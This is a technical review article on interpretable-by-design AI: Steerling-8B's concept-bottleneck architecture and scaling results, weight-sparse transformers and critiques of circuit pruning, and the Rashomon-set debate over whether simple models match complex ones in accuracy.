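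Earlier designs were smaller. In 2025 Sun and colleagues built concept bottlenecks into language models, using concepts that ChatGPT supplied for tasks such as sorting news articles into world, sport, business and technology. Concepts chosen for such tasks are too narrow for a model that also has to write code or discuss medicine. In 2023 Hewitt and colleagues introduced Backpack models, which attach several "sense vectors" to each token instead of using named concepts. The word "bank" might have one for money and another for rivers.

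PRISM (Ley et al., 2026) builds each prediction from a few learned prototypes, each of which corresponds to a group of similar training examples. Looking up these examples is about 500 times faster than using influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a prediction. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs' technical report on Steerling-8B, all these designs operate at a substantially smaller scale.

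### Building the list

Guide Labs found no existing list of concepts broad enough for a general language model, so its researchers built one. They divided 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers and code, into 44 million short passages. The language model Mistral Small gave each passage about 10 to 15 tags. The researchers grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones and had Mistral name the rest. After merging near-duplicates and adding about 130 labels for matters such as tone, they had 33,732 concepts.

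They then trained a smaller model to label 1.5 trillion tokens of text. Its labels are noisy. Mistral rated how present the labeled concepts were in new passages, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the text), and the average was 2.94, just below "moderately present". Mistral's ratings may be slightly low, since people rated samples from the earlier stages about 0.4 points higher.

A language model can give a plausible name to a meaningless cluster, so the researchers also had people check the concepts. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that are unusually common in passages with that label. Nine people saw only these words, suggested a name and judged whether the words formed a recognizable concept. They said yes in 55% of responses, were unsure in 27% and found the words incoherent in 17%.

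Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from.

| Source of the name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A concept with a similar description | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

Mistral's names fit the words well, at least in this small sample. But the study tested only the list, so it can't show that the part of Steerling-8B called "tenancy law" responds to tenancy law.

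A fixed list of concepts does make models easier to compare. Models that Guide Labs trains with the same list at least use the same concept names, whereas the concepts in the ImageNet bottlenecks changed when researchers prompted GPT-3 for a second list.

### An exact sum

Steerling-8B is a transformer with 32 layers. It is a *diffusion* model, which means that it starts with a block of 64 masked tokens and fills in the ones it is most confident about first. An *autoregressive* model, the more common kind, writes from left to right. After the last layer, Steerling-8B divides the hidden state, h, into three parts:

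h = known + discovered + residual

To calculate the known part, the model gives each named concept a score between 0 and 1, multiplies the score by that concept's learned vector, and adds up the results. It calculates the discovered part the same way from 101,196 concepts that it learned without labels. The residual is whatever remains.

The final step from hidden state to logits is linear, so the logit for any token is also a sum of three parts:

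logit = known contribution + discovered contribution + residual contribution

Suppose "tenancy law" has a score of 0.8, and multiplying its vector by the output weights for "eviction" gives 1.5. The concept then adds 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 to the logit for "eviction". This calculation is exact, and a reader can list the contributions much as in an additive model. In the finished model, though, the list can include up to 32 named and 128 discovered concepts for each token, whereas people in the bird experiment did best with seven terms.

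An exact sum doesn't guarantee a meaningful one. Because the model calculates the residual by subtracting the other two parts from h, the three parts always add up to h, whatever the concepts are. If someone replaced every concept vector with a random one, the residual would make up the difference and the output would stay the same. The concepts therefore get their meaning from training, which minimizes four losses together:

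- The *language modelling loss* penalizes wrong predictions of masked tokens.
- The *concept loss* penalizes concept scores that disagree with the labels. Since a label applies to a whole passage, the model combines the scores of the masked tokens into a probability that the concept appears at least once. Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.
- The *reconstruction loss* trains the discovered concepts to match what is left of h after subtracting the correct named concepts.
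- The *independence loss* penalizes linear correlation between the known and discovered parts, so that they don't store the same information twice.

Training also switches off parts of the residual at random, which discourages the model from relying on it.

Guide Labs acknowledges that leakage is still possible, giving the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. To limit this, the researchers often replaced the model's concept scores with the correct labels during training. When they phased out these replacements entirely in a trial with a smaller model, the concepts' vectors matched their names much less well, scoring about 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7. They kept the replacements throughout Steerling-8B's main training run, then stopped using them in a later stage because no labels are available when the model writes new text.

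### The case that scale helps

To test the effect of scale, the researchers trained autoregressive and diffusion models with and without the concept layer. The transformers had between 9 million and 5.7 billion weights. In both kinds of model, prediction loss fell with more compute (arithmetic operations used in training) at least as fast with the concept layer as without it. From the smaller diffusion models, the researchers predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and its actual loss was 2.72.

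They then measured four properties of the models with concepts:

| Metric | What it measures | Predicted for Steerling-8B | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Errors in detecting named concepts (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Correlation between the known and discovered parts (lower is better) | 2.157 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution | Share of the prediction from known and discovered concepts | 0.915 | 0.876 |
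| Label alignment | Match between a concept's name and the tokens it promotes, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.77 |

All four improved with compute in both kinds of model. The predictions come from fitting this formula to the smaller models:

metric = e ± A / C^β

C is compute, e is the value the metric approaches, and A and β describe how far from e the metric starts and how quickly it approaches e. The formula accounts for 49% to 75% of the variation among the models, as measured by R².

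Two models can use the same compute differently, because a larger model trained on less text can cost as much as a smaller one trained on more. The researchers therefore fitted a second formula, with separate terms for the number of weights, P, and the number of training tokens, D:

metric = e ± (A₁ / P^α + A₂ / D^β)

This raised R² to between 0.62 and 0.94. Concept loss and independence loss depend mainly on the number of weights, label alignment depends mainly on the amount of text, and concept contribution depends on both. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) suggests that a larger model has more room to keep many concepts separate, while more text clarifies what each concept means. A developer with a fixed budget therefore can't get the best result on all four metrics at once.

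### How far the trend can be trusted

The second formula, which has separate terms for weights and text, fits better than the one that uses compute alone, but its forecasts are less encouraging. Concept contribution in diffusion models appears to approach 1 under the compute-only formula, but levels off at about 0.86 under the second. Steerling-8B is already slightly above that level, at 0.876.

The forecasts for independence loss differ even more. The first formula predicted 2.157, so Guide Labs describes the actual value of 1.550 as better than expected. The second predicted 0.624, and by that forecast the result is much worse than expected.

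Guide Labs says its evidence covers three orders of magnitude of compute, but the smaller models with concepts span only about a 31-fold range. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these, but it is a single model with different training data and schedules. It is also a diffusion model, so the evidence for autoregressive models comes only from the 31-fold range.

The smallest models may exaggerate the benefit of growth. They all had to use the full list of concepts, which took up most of their weights:

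| Weights in the transformer | Weights with the concept layer | Concept layer's share |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 83 million | 89% |
| 87 million | 191 million | 55% |
| 780 million | 954 million | 18% |
| 5,694 million | 6,007 million | 5% |

The smallest transformer has a hidden state of 320 numbers, or about one for every 105 named concepts. Steerling-8B has 4,096, or one for every eight. Some of the improvement with scale may therefore come from having more numbers per concept. The researchers say that the concept list was too large for the smallest models, which held them back and made prediction loss appear to fall faster with compute. It could also have made the interpretability metrics appear to improve faster. Giving smaller models shorter lists, or repeating the fits without the smallest models, would help separate this effect from other benefits of scale.

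The improvement is still useful if 33,732 concepts are enough. But a more capable model may make distinctions that the listed concepts don't cover, and Guide Labs hopes to eventually use millions of concepts. The experiments don't show what happens when the list grows along with the model.

Two of the metrics are also hard to interpret on their own. Concept loss is an average over 33,732 concepts, almost all absent from any given passage. In one test, the labelling model assigned about eight concepts per passage. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002.

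Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) offers better evidence that the model detects its concepts, with an AUC of 0.962 on new text. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version of the design, in which larger models detected concepts with about the same AUC as smaller ones.

Mistral rates label alignment by comparing a concept's name and description with the tokens that its vector promotes most. A score of 4 means that most tokens fit, and 3 means that a significant number don't. Mistral also produced the original tags and named the concepts, so the same mistaken association could affect both the name and the rating. The researchers cite their human study to support this method, but the people in that study rated names against words from the passages, not against tokens promoted by Steerling-8B.

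### How much do the named concepts contribute?

The concept contribution of 0.876 seems to suggest that a reader can understand most of each prediction. But it counts discovered concepts, which have no human label in advance. The formula, which ignores plus and minus signs, is:

(known + discovered) / (known + discovered + residual)

Suppose the known (named) concepts add 2.0 to a logit, the discovered concepts add 3.0 and the residual adds 0.7. The concept contribution is 5.0 / 5.7 = 88%, but the known concepts supply only 2.0 / 5.7 = 35%. If the known concepts added just 0.2 and the discovered concepts added 4.8, the concept contribution would still be 88%.

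Ignoring the signs can also hide how much the residual matters. If the known part adds 4 to the logit, the discovered part subtracts 3 and the residual adds 1, the concept contribution is 7/8, or 0.875. But the logit is 2, and without the residual it would be 1.

The technical report combines named and discovered concepts in a single figure. An outside test suggests that the named share is small. In *Can You See What's Inside?*, Morishige (2026) ran the February release of Steerling-8B on the sentence "Python is a popular programming language". Named concepts accounted for 7–18% of the total for each token, and discovered concepts made up the majority. The test used one short sentence, and Morishige doesn't explain how the shares were calculated, so the figures are only a rough indication.

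The active named concepts made partial sense. For "popular", the highest-scoring concept was associated with "popular" and "famous". For "Python", the highest-scoring concept was associated with programming terms such as "TypeString", which suggests that the model detected that the subject was code but had no better match among its leading concepts.

People can try to name the discovered concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes one that detects British spelling, one for "you" in six languages and one for broken text encoding. Naming them is a post-hoc explanation, much like naming the features of a sparse autoencoder. But the model uses the concept vectors in its own calculation, so an auditor doesn't need to train a second network to find them.

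The discovered concepts also overlap heavily. To save memory, Guide Labs builds all 101,196 of their vectors from 256 shared ones, so different combinations of concepts can add up to nearly the same total. The discovered concepts listed for a prediction may therefore be one of several sets that explain it equally well. Many of the 33,732 named concepts must overlap too, because a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 vectors at right angles to one another. Guide Labs argues that its design avoids superposition because each concept has its own vector, but separate vectors can still overlap.

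### What went wrong in training

Some problems appeared in the full run but not in small trials. The independence loss stayed low for most of the main training run, then rose sharply in the final third to a peak of about 2.7. The known and discovered parts had begun to store the same information. The researchers attribute this to two simultaneous changes: the model had to predict text with up to about 80% of the tokens masked, and it was relying more on its own concept scores instead of the correct labels.

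They addressed this in *mid-training*, a shorter second stage, where they returned to a more even range of masking and added a penalty for correlation between the known part and the residual. The independence loss fell from 1.907 at the end of the main run to 1.546. It then rose to 2.863 when they trained the model to follow instructions, although concept contribution and label alignment improved slightly, to 0.893 and 3.81.

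These swings make it hard to attribute the independence loss to scale. In the smaller models, the final phase of training alone reduced it by a factor of 3 to 10.

The residual was also difficult to remove. Ismail and colleagues had described a stricter design with no residual, in which all information had to pass through the known and discovered concepts, and reported almost the same accuracy as in ordinary models. In a later trial, a model with 1.5 billion weights and no residual scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, compared with 36% for a model with a residual. The model without a residual also had a much higher prediction loss, so Guide Labs kept the residual. The stricter design may have lost more accuracy in the later trial because the discovered concepts were by then limited to combinations of 256 vectors.

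### Turning a concept up

If a concept's vector means what its name suggests, adding more of it, which is called *steering*, should move the text towards that subject. Morishige asked Steerling-8B to complete a sentence about the most important consideration when renting an apartment. The model wrote about location at first, then about rent payments and eviction after Morishige turned up the concept for relations between tenants and landlords. Turning it up further reduced the output to repeated tokens.

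A more systematic test of steering used 72 randomly chosen concepts. Mistral rated how clearly the concept appeared in the text and how well the text read, each from 0 to 2. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either rating is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, before mid-training | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, before mid-training | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
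| Steering, after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Before mid-training, steering brought out the concept more strongly than describing it in the prompt, but produced much worse text. Roughly a third of concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers turned them up. They associate this problem with less common concepts.

This is because the exact sum applies after the last layer, but when steering, the researchers also add the concept's vector in earlier layers. Training had never included such a change, so in mid-training they added concept vectors at chosen tokens and rewarded the model for activating the concept and using words typical of it.

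This helped, but the steered model still scored slightly lower than prompting had before mid-training. The special training also accounted for only part of the improvement. In a shorter trial, mid-training without it gave a combined score of 1.088, and adding it raised the score to 1.189.

### Do the concepts drive the answers?

A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. The architecture alone doesn't rule this out, because the residual makes up for any wrong concept score.

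Some experiments make the worst case less likely. Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the trained model has only a small effect on several benchmarks, so the known and discovered parts together must contain most of the information those benchmarks require. Steering shows that named concepts can change the output. But neither result shows how much the model depends on the named concepts in normal use. Removing only the known part and measuring how much worse the predictions become would test this directly.

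When Guide Labs released the model, it also advertised that users could trace any output to the training data behind it. In the technical report, it claims only that the software finds training passages that resemble the output, which doesn't show that those passages caused it.

In the report, Guide Labs promises answers to specific questions about inputs, concepts and similar training passages, but explicitly does not claim that people can understand the entire model. The 32 layers that produce Steerling-8B's hidden state are as hard to interpret as those of other transformers. If the model gives "tenancy law" a score of 0.8, a reader can calculate exactly how much that adds to the logit for "eviction", but cannot tell how those layers produced the 0.8.

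## Can a transformer's weights be made readable?

In an ordinary transformer, such as the one inside Steerling-8B, each neuron connects to thousands of others, which makes the layers hard to interpret. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers described small transformers trained with very few connections, in which they could trace some simple behaviours weight by weight. But these models need far more computing power than ordinary ones of the same ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping larger ones readable. A later replication found that the method for isolating a behaviour can produce a neat explanation of something the model doesn't do.

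*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), an earlier attempt, kept the connections and changed how neurons respond. It multiplied each neuron's value by its softmax weight within its layer. If two neurons have values of 4 and 1, this changes them to 3.8 and 0.05, so the strongest neurons dominate. In blinded experiments, more of the neurons responded to something people could recognize, and the models performed about as well as before. However, the researchers found evidence that the change made some features readable by hiding others, as superposition would predict.

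### Training with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After each training update, they kept only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix had the weights 0.9, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 and could keep two, they would keep 0.9 and −0.5. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough.

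The models start with all their weights and gradually lose most of them, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The researchers also kept only roughly the strongest quarter of the activation values at each point in the network.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. One is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. To find the parts of a model responsible for a task, they *pruned* it, searching for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task. Each part, called a *node*, is a single neuron or a single *channel*, which is one number in a hidden state or in an attention head's queries, keys or values.

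The search freezes every other node at its average value, so it carries no information about the particular text. The search stops at a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The nodes left unfrozen form a *circuit*, and the non-zero weights between them are its *edges*.

Circuits in a sparse model were about one sixteenth the size of those in a dense (ordinary) model with the same prediction loss. Freezing only the circuit's nodes and leaving the rest of the sparse model running made it do much worse on the task, so the model does depend on those nodes.

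### Closing a quotation

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and nine edges. It works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. It therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark.

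Suppose the opening mark is one of 20 tokens, its attention score is 6 and all the other scores are 0. The softmax gives the mark over 95% of the weight. If a double mark has a value of +1, a single mark has a value of −1 and all other tokens have values of 0, the head outputs about +0.95 or −0.95. Unlike an ordinary attention map, this circuit shows why the head attends to the mark and what it does with the information.

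The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues think a person could probably have worked out this circuit without knowing the task in advance. Some but not all of its nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data.

### A failure that the circuit predicted

Another task is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is nested inside another. The circuit detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far. A second head makes the model predict two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

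An average is a poor substitute for a count. The table uses invented numbers and assumes the model predicts two closing brackets when the average exceeds 0.075.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | One, correct |
| Short nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two, correct |
| Long nested list | 2 | 80 | 0.025 | One, wrong |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 30 | 0.10 | Two, wrong |

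Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit and found them in the full model. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long nested lists. Correctly predicting how the full model behaves on new inputs is better evidence than a small circuit alone.

The bracket circuit is also harder to find. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the simplified account omits other parts that have 1,217 more edges. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task. They chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. They could only partly explain the third, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string.

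### What improves with scale

For these models, "larger" can mean more weights in total or more weights that aren't zero. The two have different effects on readability.

| Change | Ability to predict code | Size of circuits |
|---|---|---|
| More zeros, same total number of weights | Worse | Smaller |
| More weights in total, same number of non-zero ones | Better | Smaller |
| More training text | Better | Generally larger |

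The second row is encouraging. Doubling a model's width gives it about four times as many possible weights. If the number of non-zero weights stays the same, each neuron has half as many connections on average. Training can also select those connections from a larger set, so the model can become both more capable and easier to trace.

But nearly all the added weights are zeros. A much more capable model would presumably need more non-zero weights too, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. By comparison, the smallest GPT-2 has 124 million weights, almost all non-zero.

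Another obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as equally capable dense models, both to train and to run. AI chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100, for example, can do about 989 trillion operations per second this way, but only about 60 trillion with its other circuits. The non-zero weights in a sparse model are scattered through its matrices, so they don't form solid blocks. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models of this kind will never be as efficient as dense ones.

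OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes either finding more efficient training methods or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues began work on the second approach by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its hidden states and those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to predict the other type. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect.

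### A circuit for a nonsense task

In February 2026 Jacob Drori published a replication using models trained on simple English stories. On two of three tasks, circuits were again smaller in the sparse models than in the dense one. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits. Drori then tested whether the circuits showed what the full models were doing.

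Drori tested pruning on a nonsensical task. In the original task, the model had to continue a sentence such as "when Rita went home," with "she", or with "he" after a male name. Drori changed the right answers to "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version needed about ten nodes, so the nonsense version was only somewhat harder. Nothing in training should have taught the model the nonsense rule, so pruning had evidently assembled the circuit from parts that normally do other things.

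Circuits for sensible tasks could mislead as well. One attention head picked out the name in the sentence in the full model, but attended equally to every word after pruning. The pruned circuit worked only because its remaining channels hardly responded to anything except names. Pruning also changed the meaning of other nodes, including one that distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned version.

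The most serious problem appeared in sentences with two names, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. In the examples Drori used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits almost always failed when both people had the same gender, while the full model chose the right pronoun in 81% of those cases. These circuits therefore used a shortcut that the full model could not have been relying on.

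Part of the explanation is that transformers rescale the hidden state to a standard size. Suppose a few nodes contribute 1 unit towards "she" in a hidden state of size 100. If pruning shrinks the state to size 5 but keeps those nodes, rescaling raises their share from 1% to 20%. A contribution that hardly mattered in the full model can then decide the answer. When Drori kept the rescaling fixed at its original values, the circuits became much larger. The larger model's circuits then handled same-gender sentences better, but the smaller model's did worse.

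These results count against the pruning method, not against sparse training. A sparse model's computations may still be simpler, even if pruning describes them wrongly. Drori also froze the removed nodes at zero instead of at their averages, because this gave smaller circuits. Using averages would have required about 100 nodes for the pronoun circuit, but Drori later suspected it would have been more faithful. The failures therefore don't show how often Gao and colleagues' own circuits are wrong, and the bracket circuit did predict the full model's mistakes. Researchers should still compare sparse and dense models again with a more reliable way of finding circuits.

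*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that the worse of two circuits found by an automatic search can receive the better score on standard measures of faithfulness. In one set of such cases, choosing the circuit with the better score reduced performance on new examples by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

### Reading one weight at a time

One way to avoid pruning is to study each weight separately. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed in a large collection of text. A language model then proposed up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

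They tested each rule by removing the weight everywhere, then restoring it only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, the rule accounts for 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.009, the rest of the text accounts for 10%. To pass, a rule had to account for at least 75% of the effect, with the rest of the text accounting for at most 25%, and it had to apply to at most half of the text. Without that last limit, a rule that applied everywhere would pass.

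The table shows how many of the non-zero weights they sampled from the MLPs had a rule that reliably passed on new text.

| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model (Python code) | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (stories) | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model (general text) | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest to compare because they have the same design and were trained on the same stories. The share of readable weights was about six times as high in the sparse model as in the other. In both sparse models, roughly a quarter of the weights with the largest effects had a reliable rule.

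The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 12–31%, but even that leaves most of the non-zero weights unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that weights of zero need no explanation, so the great majority of a sparse model's weights are readable if zeros are counted. That is true but not very reassuring, since the model's computation depends entirely on the non-zero weights. Some of the unexplained weights may have a clear role that the rules couldn't express, because the rules were mostly based on one word or its neighbours and couldn't easily describe a state such as being inside an unfinished string.

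A rule also describes when a weight matters but not what it does. In one neuron that responds to numbers, separate weights matter for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. This is more precise than labelling the neuron "numbers", but it doesn't explain how the model uses those weights.

### Removing weights after training

Deleting most of the weights from an ordinary model would take much less compute. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from transformers that classify ImageNet photographs, then retrained the models to recover some of the lost accuracy. The main model's accuracy fell by only a few percentage points with 70% removed, but from 83.7% to about 62% with 90% removed.

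Zhang then looked for the nodes behind each of 100 classes, using a version of Gao and colleagues' method that corrected two of the problems Drori had found. Zhang searched for circuits that reproduced the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels, and limited the effect of rescaling. The average circuit contained 15.0% of the nodes (about 11,000) in the original model and 15.6–15.9% in the pruned versions. Without the limit on rescaling, the pruned models' circuits could look smaller than the original's.

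The nodes did matter to their classes. When Zhang removed 70% of the weights without retraining, restoring the deleted weights within a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage to that class. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%.

Pruned circuits did contain about three or nine times fewer weights, but only because Zhang had removed weights from the whole model. Some of the sixteenfold difference that Gao and colleagues found could likewise come from having fewer edges per node, because they measured circuits mainly by their edges. Between two groups of ten nodes, for example, a dense model has 100 edges, while a sparse one might have only 20. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on two tasks.

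Zhang suspects the timing of the removal matters. If a model is sparse during training, training can organize its calculations around the few connections it has, while later pruning only thins out existing calculations. Zhang didn't train a sparse vision model from scratch, so this remains a hypothesis.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, had more success by giving an existing model new units. They approximate each weight matrix W as a product of two sparse matrices:

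W ≈ A × B

Each new unit reads a few inputs through A and writes to a few outputs through B. After all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the smallest GPT-2 were replaced and the non-zero values adjusted, the model's loss was 3.44. A model trained from the start with the same number of non-zero weights had a loss of 3.45 but needed about 140 times as much text. The two models' circuits were of similar quality on two tasks. On two others, removing the circuit made the converted GPT-2 worse at the task but didn't make the sparse-trained model worse.

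The models in this comparison had about 68% of their weights at zero, far below the 99.9% in a model with one non-zero weight in 1,000. Yan and colleagues also applied the method to Qwen3.5-27B, which has about 27 billion weights, and again found smaller circuits than rival methods. But they replaced only one of its matrices, so the test doesn't show that the whole model would become readable.

### Few active neurons

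Another approach leaves the connections dense but allows only a few neurons to be active at once. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Each layer's MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can affect the output for a given token.

The neurons were tested for readability by having a language model describe what a neuron responds to, then use that description to predict whether the neuron would be active in new examples. Random guessing would be right half the time.

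| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Sparse model | 86.6% |
| Dense model with the same number of neurons | 66.7% |
| Dense model with the same prediction loss | 60.5% |

One neuron responds to words for planning and another to loud noises. When the model completes "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat", a circuit of 11 neurons is enough to give 95% of the original probability. Across 15 other examples, 14 circuits reached that level with at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12. These tests set the removed neurons to zero, so Drori's doubts apply here too. But in the "eat" example, the researchers also changed a neuron that responds to hunger, and the model became much less likely to predict "eat".

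Restricting the neurons costs little accuracy in this small model. From 35 versions, Korznikov and colleagues estimated that

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the width of the MLPs relative to the hidden state and K is the number of active neurons. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the MLPs 2.3 times as wide cancels this out. All 35 versions had five layers and learned from the same stories, so the formula may not hold for large models. In the widest models with the fewest active neurons, more than a fifth of the neurons were almost never active.

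The researchers intend the model mainly as a testbed. Because its neurons are already readable, the researchers can check whether post-hoc methods rediscover those neurons. They compared each neuron's output vector with the closest feature each method found, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Sparse autoencoders averaged 0.47. Transcoders, which learn to imitate an MLP's whole calculation instead of just reconstructing its output, averaged 0.71.

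## Do transparent models keep up in accuracy?

Sparse transformers need far more computing power than equally capable dense ones. Transparency requires much less of a sacrifice on tables of records. A short scorecard or a small tree often predicts loan defaults or reoffending about as well as a complex model, because chance plays a large part in such outcomes. But on a 2026 leaderboard covering 51 tables, explainable boosting machines were somewhat less accurate than the best boosted trees and clearly less accurate than pretrained neural networks. For photographs and text, no model that is transparent from input to output comes close to the accuracy of the best networks.

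### An old dispute

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman, who helped create the decision-tree algorithm CART, argued that accuracy and simplicity usually conflict. Rudin (2025) recounts in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. His random forests predicted better, but people could not interpret them.

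Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), disagreed. He had found that models with 27 to 36 inputs performed equally well on test data, and that adjusting for interactions didn't help. His scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had built from the same data. Breiman replied that Fair Isaac's method was an exception.

Rudin thinks transparent models usually match opaque ones in accuracy on tabular data with noisy outcomes. She thinks Breiman saw a conflict between accuracy and interpretability because the simple models of his time were too crude. The B he gave decision trees for prediction reflects CART, which builds trees greedily and can miss more accurate ones. Rudin also counts additive models as simple, and these can fit patterns that a linear model misses, such as a risk of reoffending that falls with age and then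 levels off.

She had a similar experience when predicting manhole fires in New York from repair tickets and cable records, some dating from the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Because the power company's engineers could read the regression, they noticed problems in the data, and fixing these improved the predictions.

### If many models are good, is one of them simple?

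Breiman also supplied the idea that Rudin uses against him. He named the Rashomon effect after a film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Formally, a model belongs to the Rashomon set if its error is at most

lowest error + θ

where θ is a tolerance that the user sets. If the best model is wrong in 30% of cases and θ is 1%, every model that is wrong in at most 31% belongs to the set. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of all models of a given kind that belong to it.

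Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, examine when a large set must include a simple model. Their easiest case treats the simple models as a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of complex models are good, a sample of 500 contains at least one good model with a probability of

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3%

Real ratios are far below 1%. The researchers estimated them for 38 public datasets by sampling decision trees seven levels deep. Even the ratios they classed as large were about one good tree in 10³⁹, so a random sample of 500 trees would almost certainly contain no good ones.

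In their more realistic case, the researchers assume that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, with nearly the same predictions, and that a small change in predictions changes the loss only slightly. If the Rashomon set is large enough, it must then contain some of these simple models. But the first assumption already includes most of the conclusion. The researchers acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to check on real data.

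They therefore also looked for indirect evidence by training five standard methods, from logistic regression to random forests, on each dataset. Whenever the Rashomon ratio was large, all five methods had similar accuracy, within about 5%. But the methods sometimes also agreed when the ratio was small. This suggests that if several very different methods do equally well, a search for a simple model is probably worth the effort. However, a 5% difference in accuracy could still mean 500 more mistakes for a lender with 10,000 applicants.

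### Why noise favours simple models

An outcome is noisy if the inputs don't fully determine it. Two borrowers with identical records may behave differently because one of them falls ill. Suppose chance reverses a share r of the outcomes. A model's measured error then becomes

r + (1 − 2r) × original error

If r is 20%, error rates of 10% and 20% rise to 26% and 32%. The better model's lead shrinks from ten percentage points to six, so more models fall within any fixed distance of the best one.

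Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe a further effect that works through the analyst's choices:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample.
2. A complex model can then look good on its training data and do worse on new cases.
3. An analyst who checks for this switches to a simpler kind of model, such as a shallower tree.
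4. A larger share of the simpler models is close to the best, so an even simpler one may do just as well.

When the researchers reversed up to a quarter of the outcomes in real datasets, the number of near-best trees grew on average. In a related test on four datasets, standard checks on held-out data selected shallower trees as noise increased. They say the evidence linking noise to the Rashomon set is mainly experimental because they lack tight mathematical bounds.

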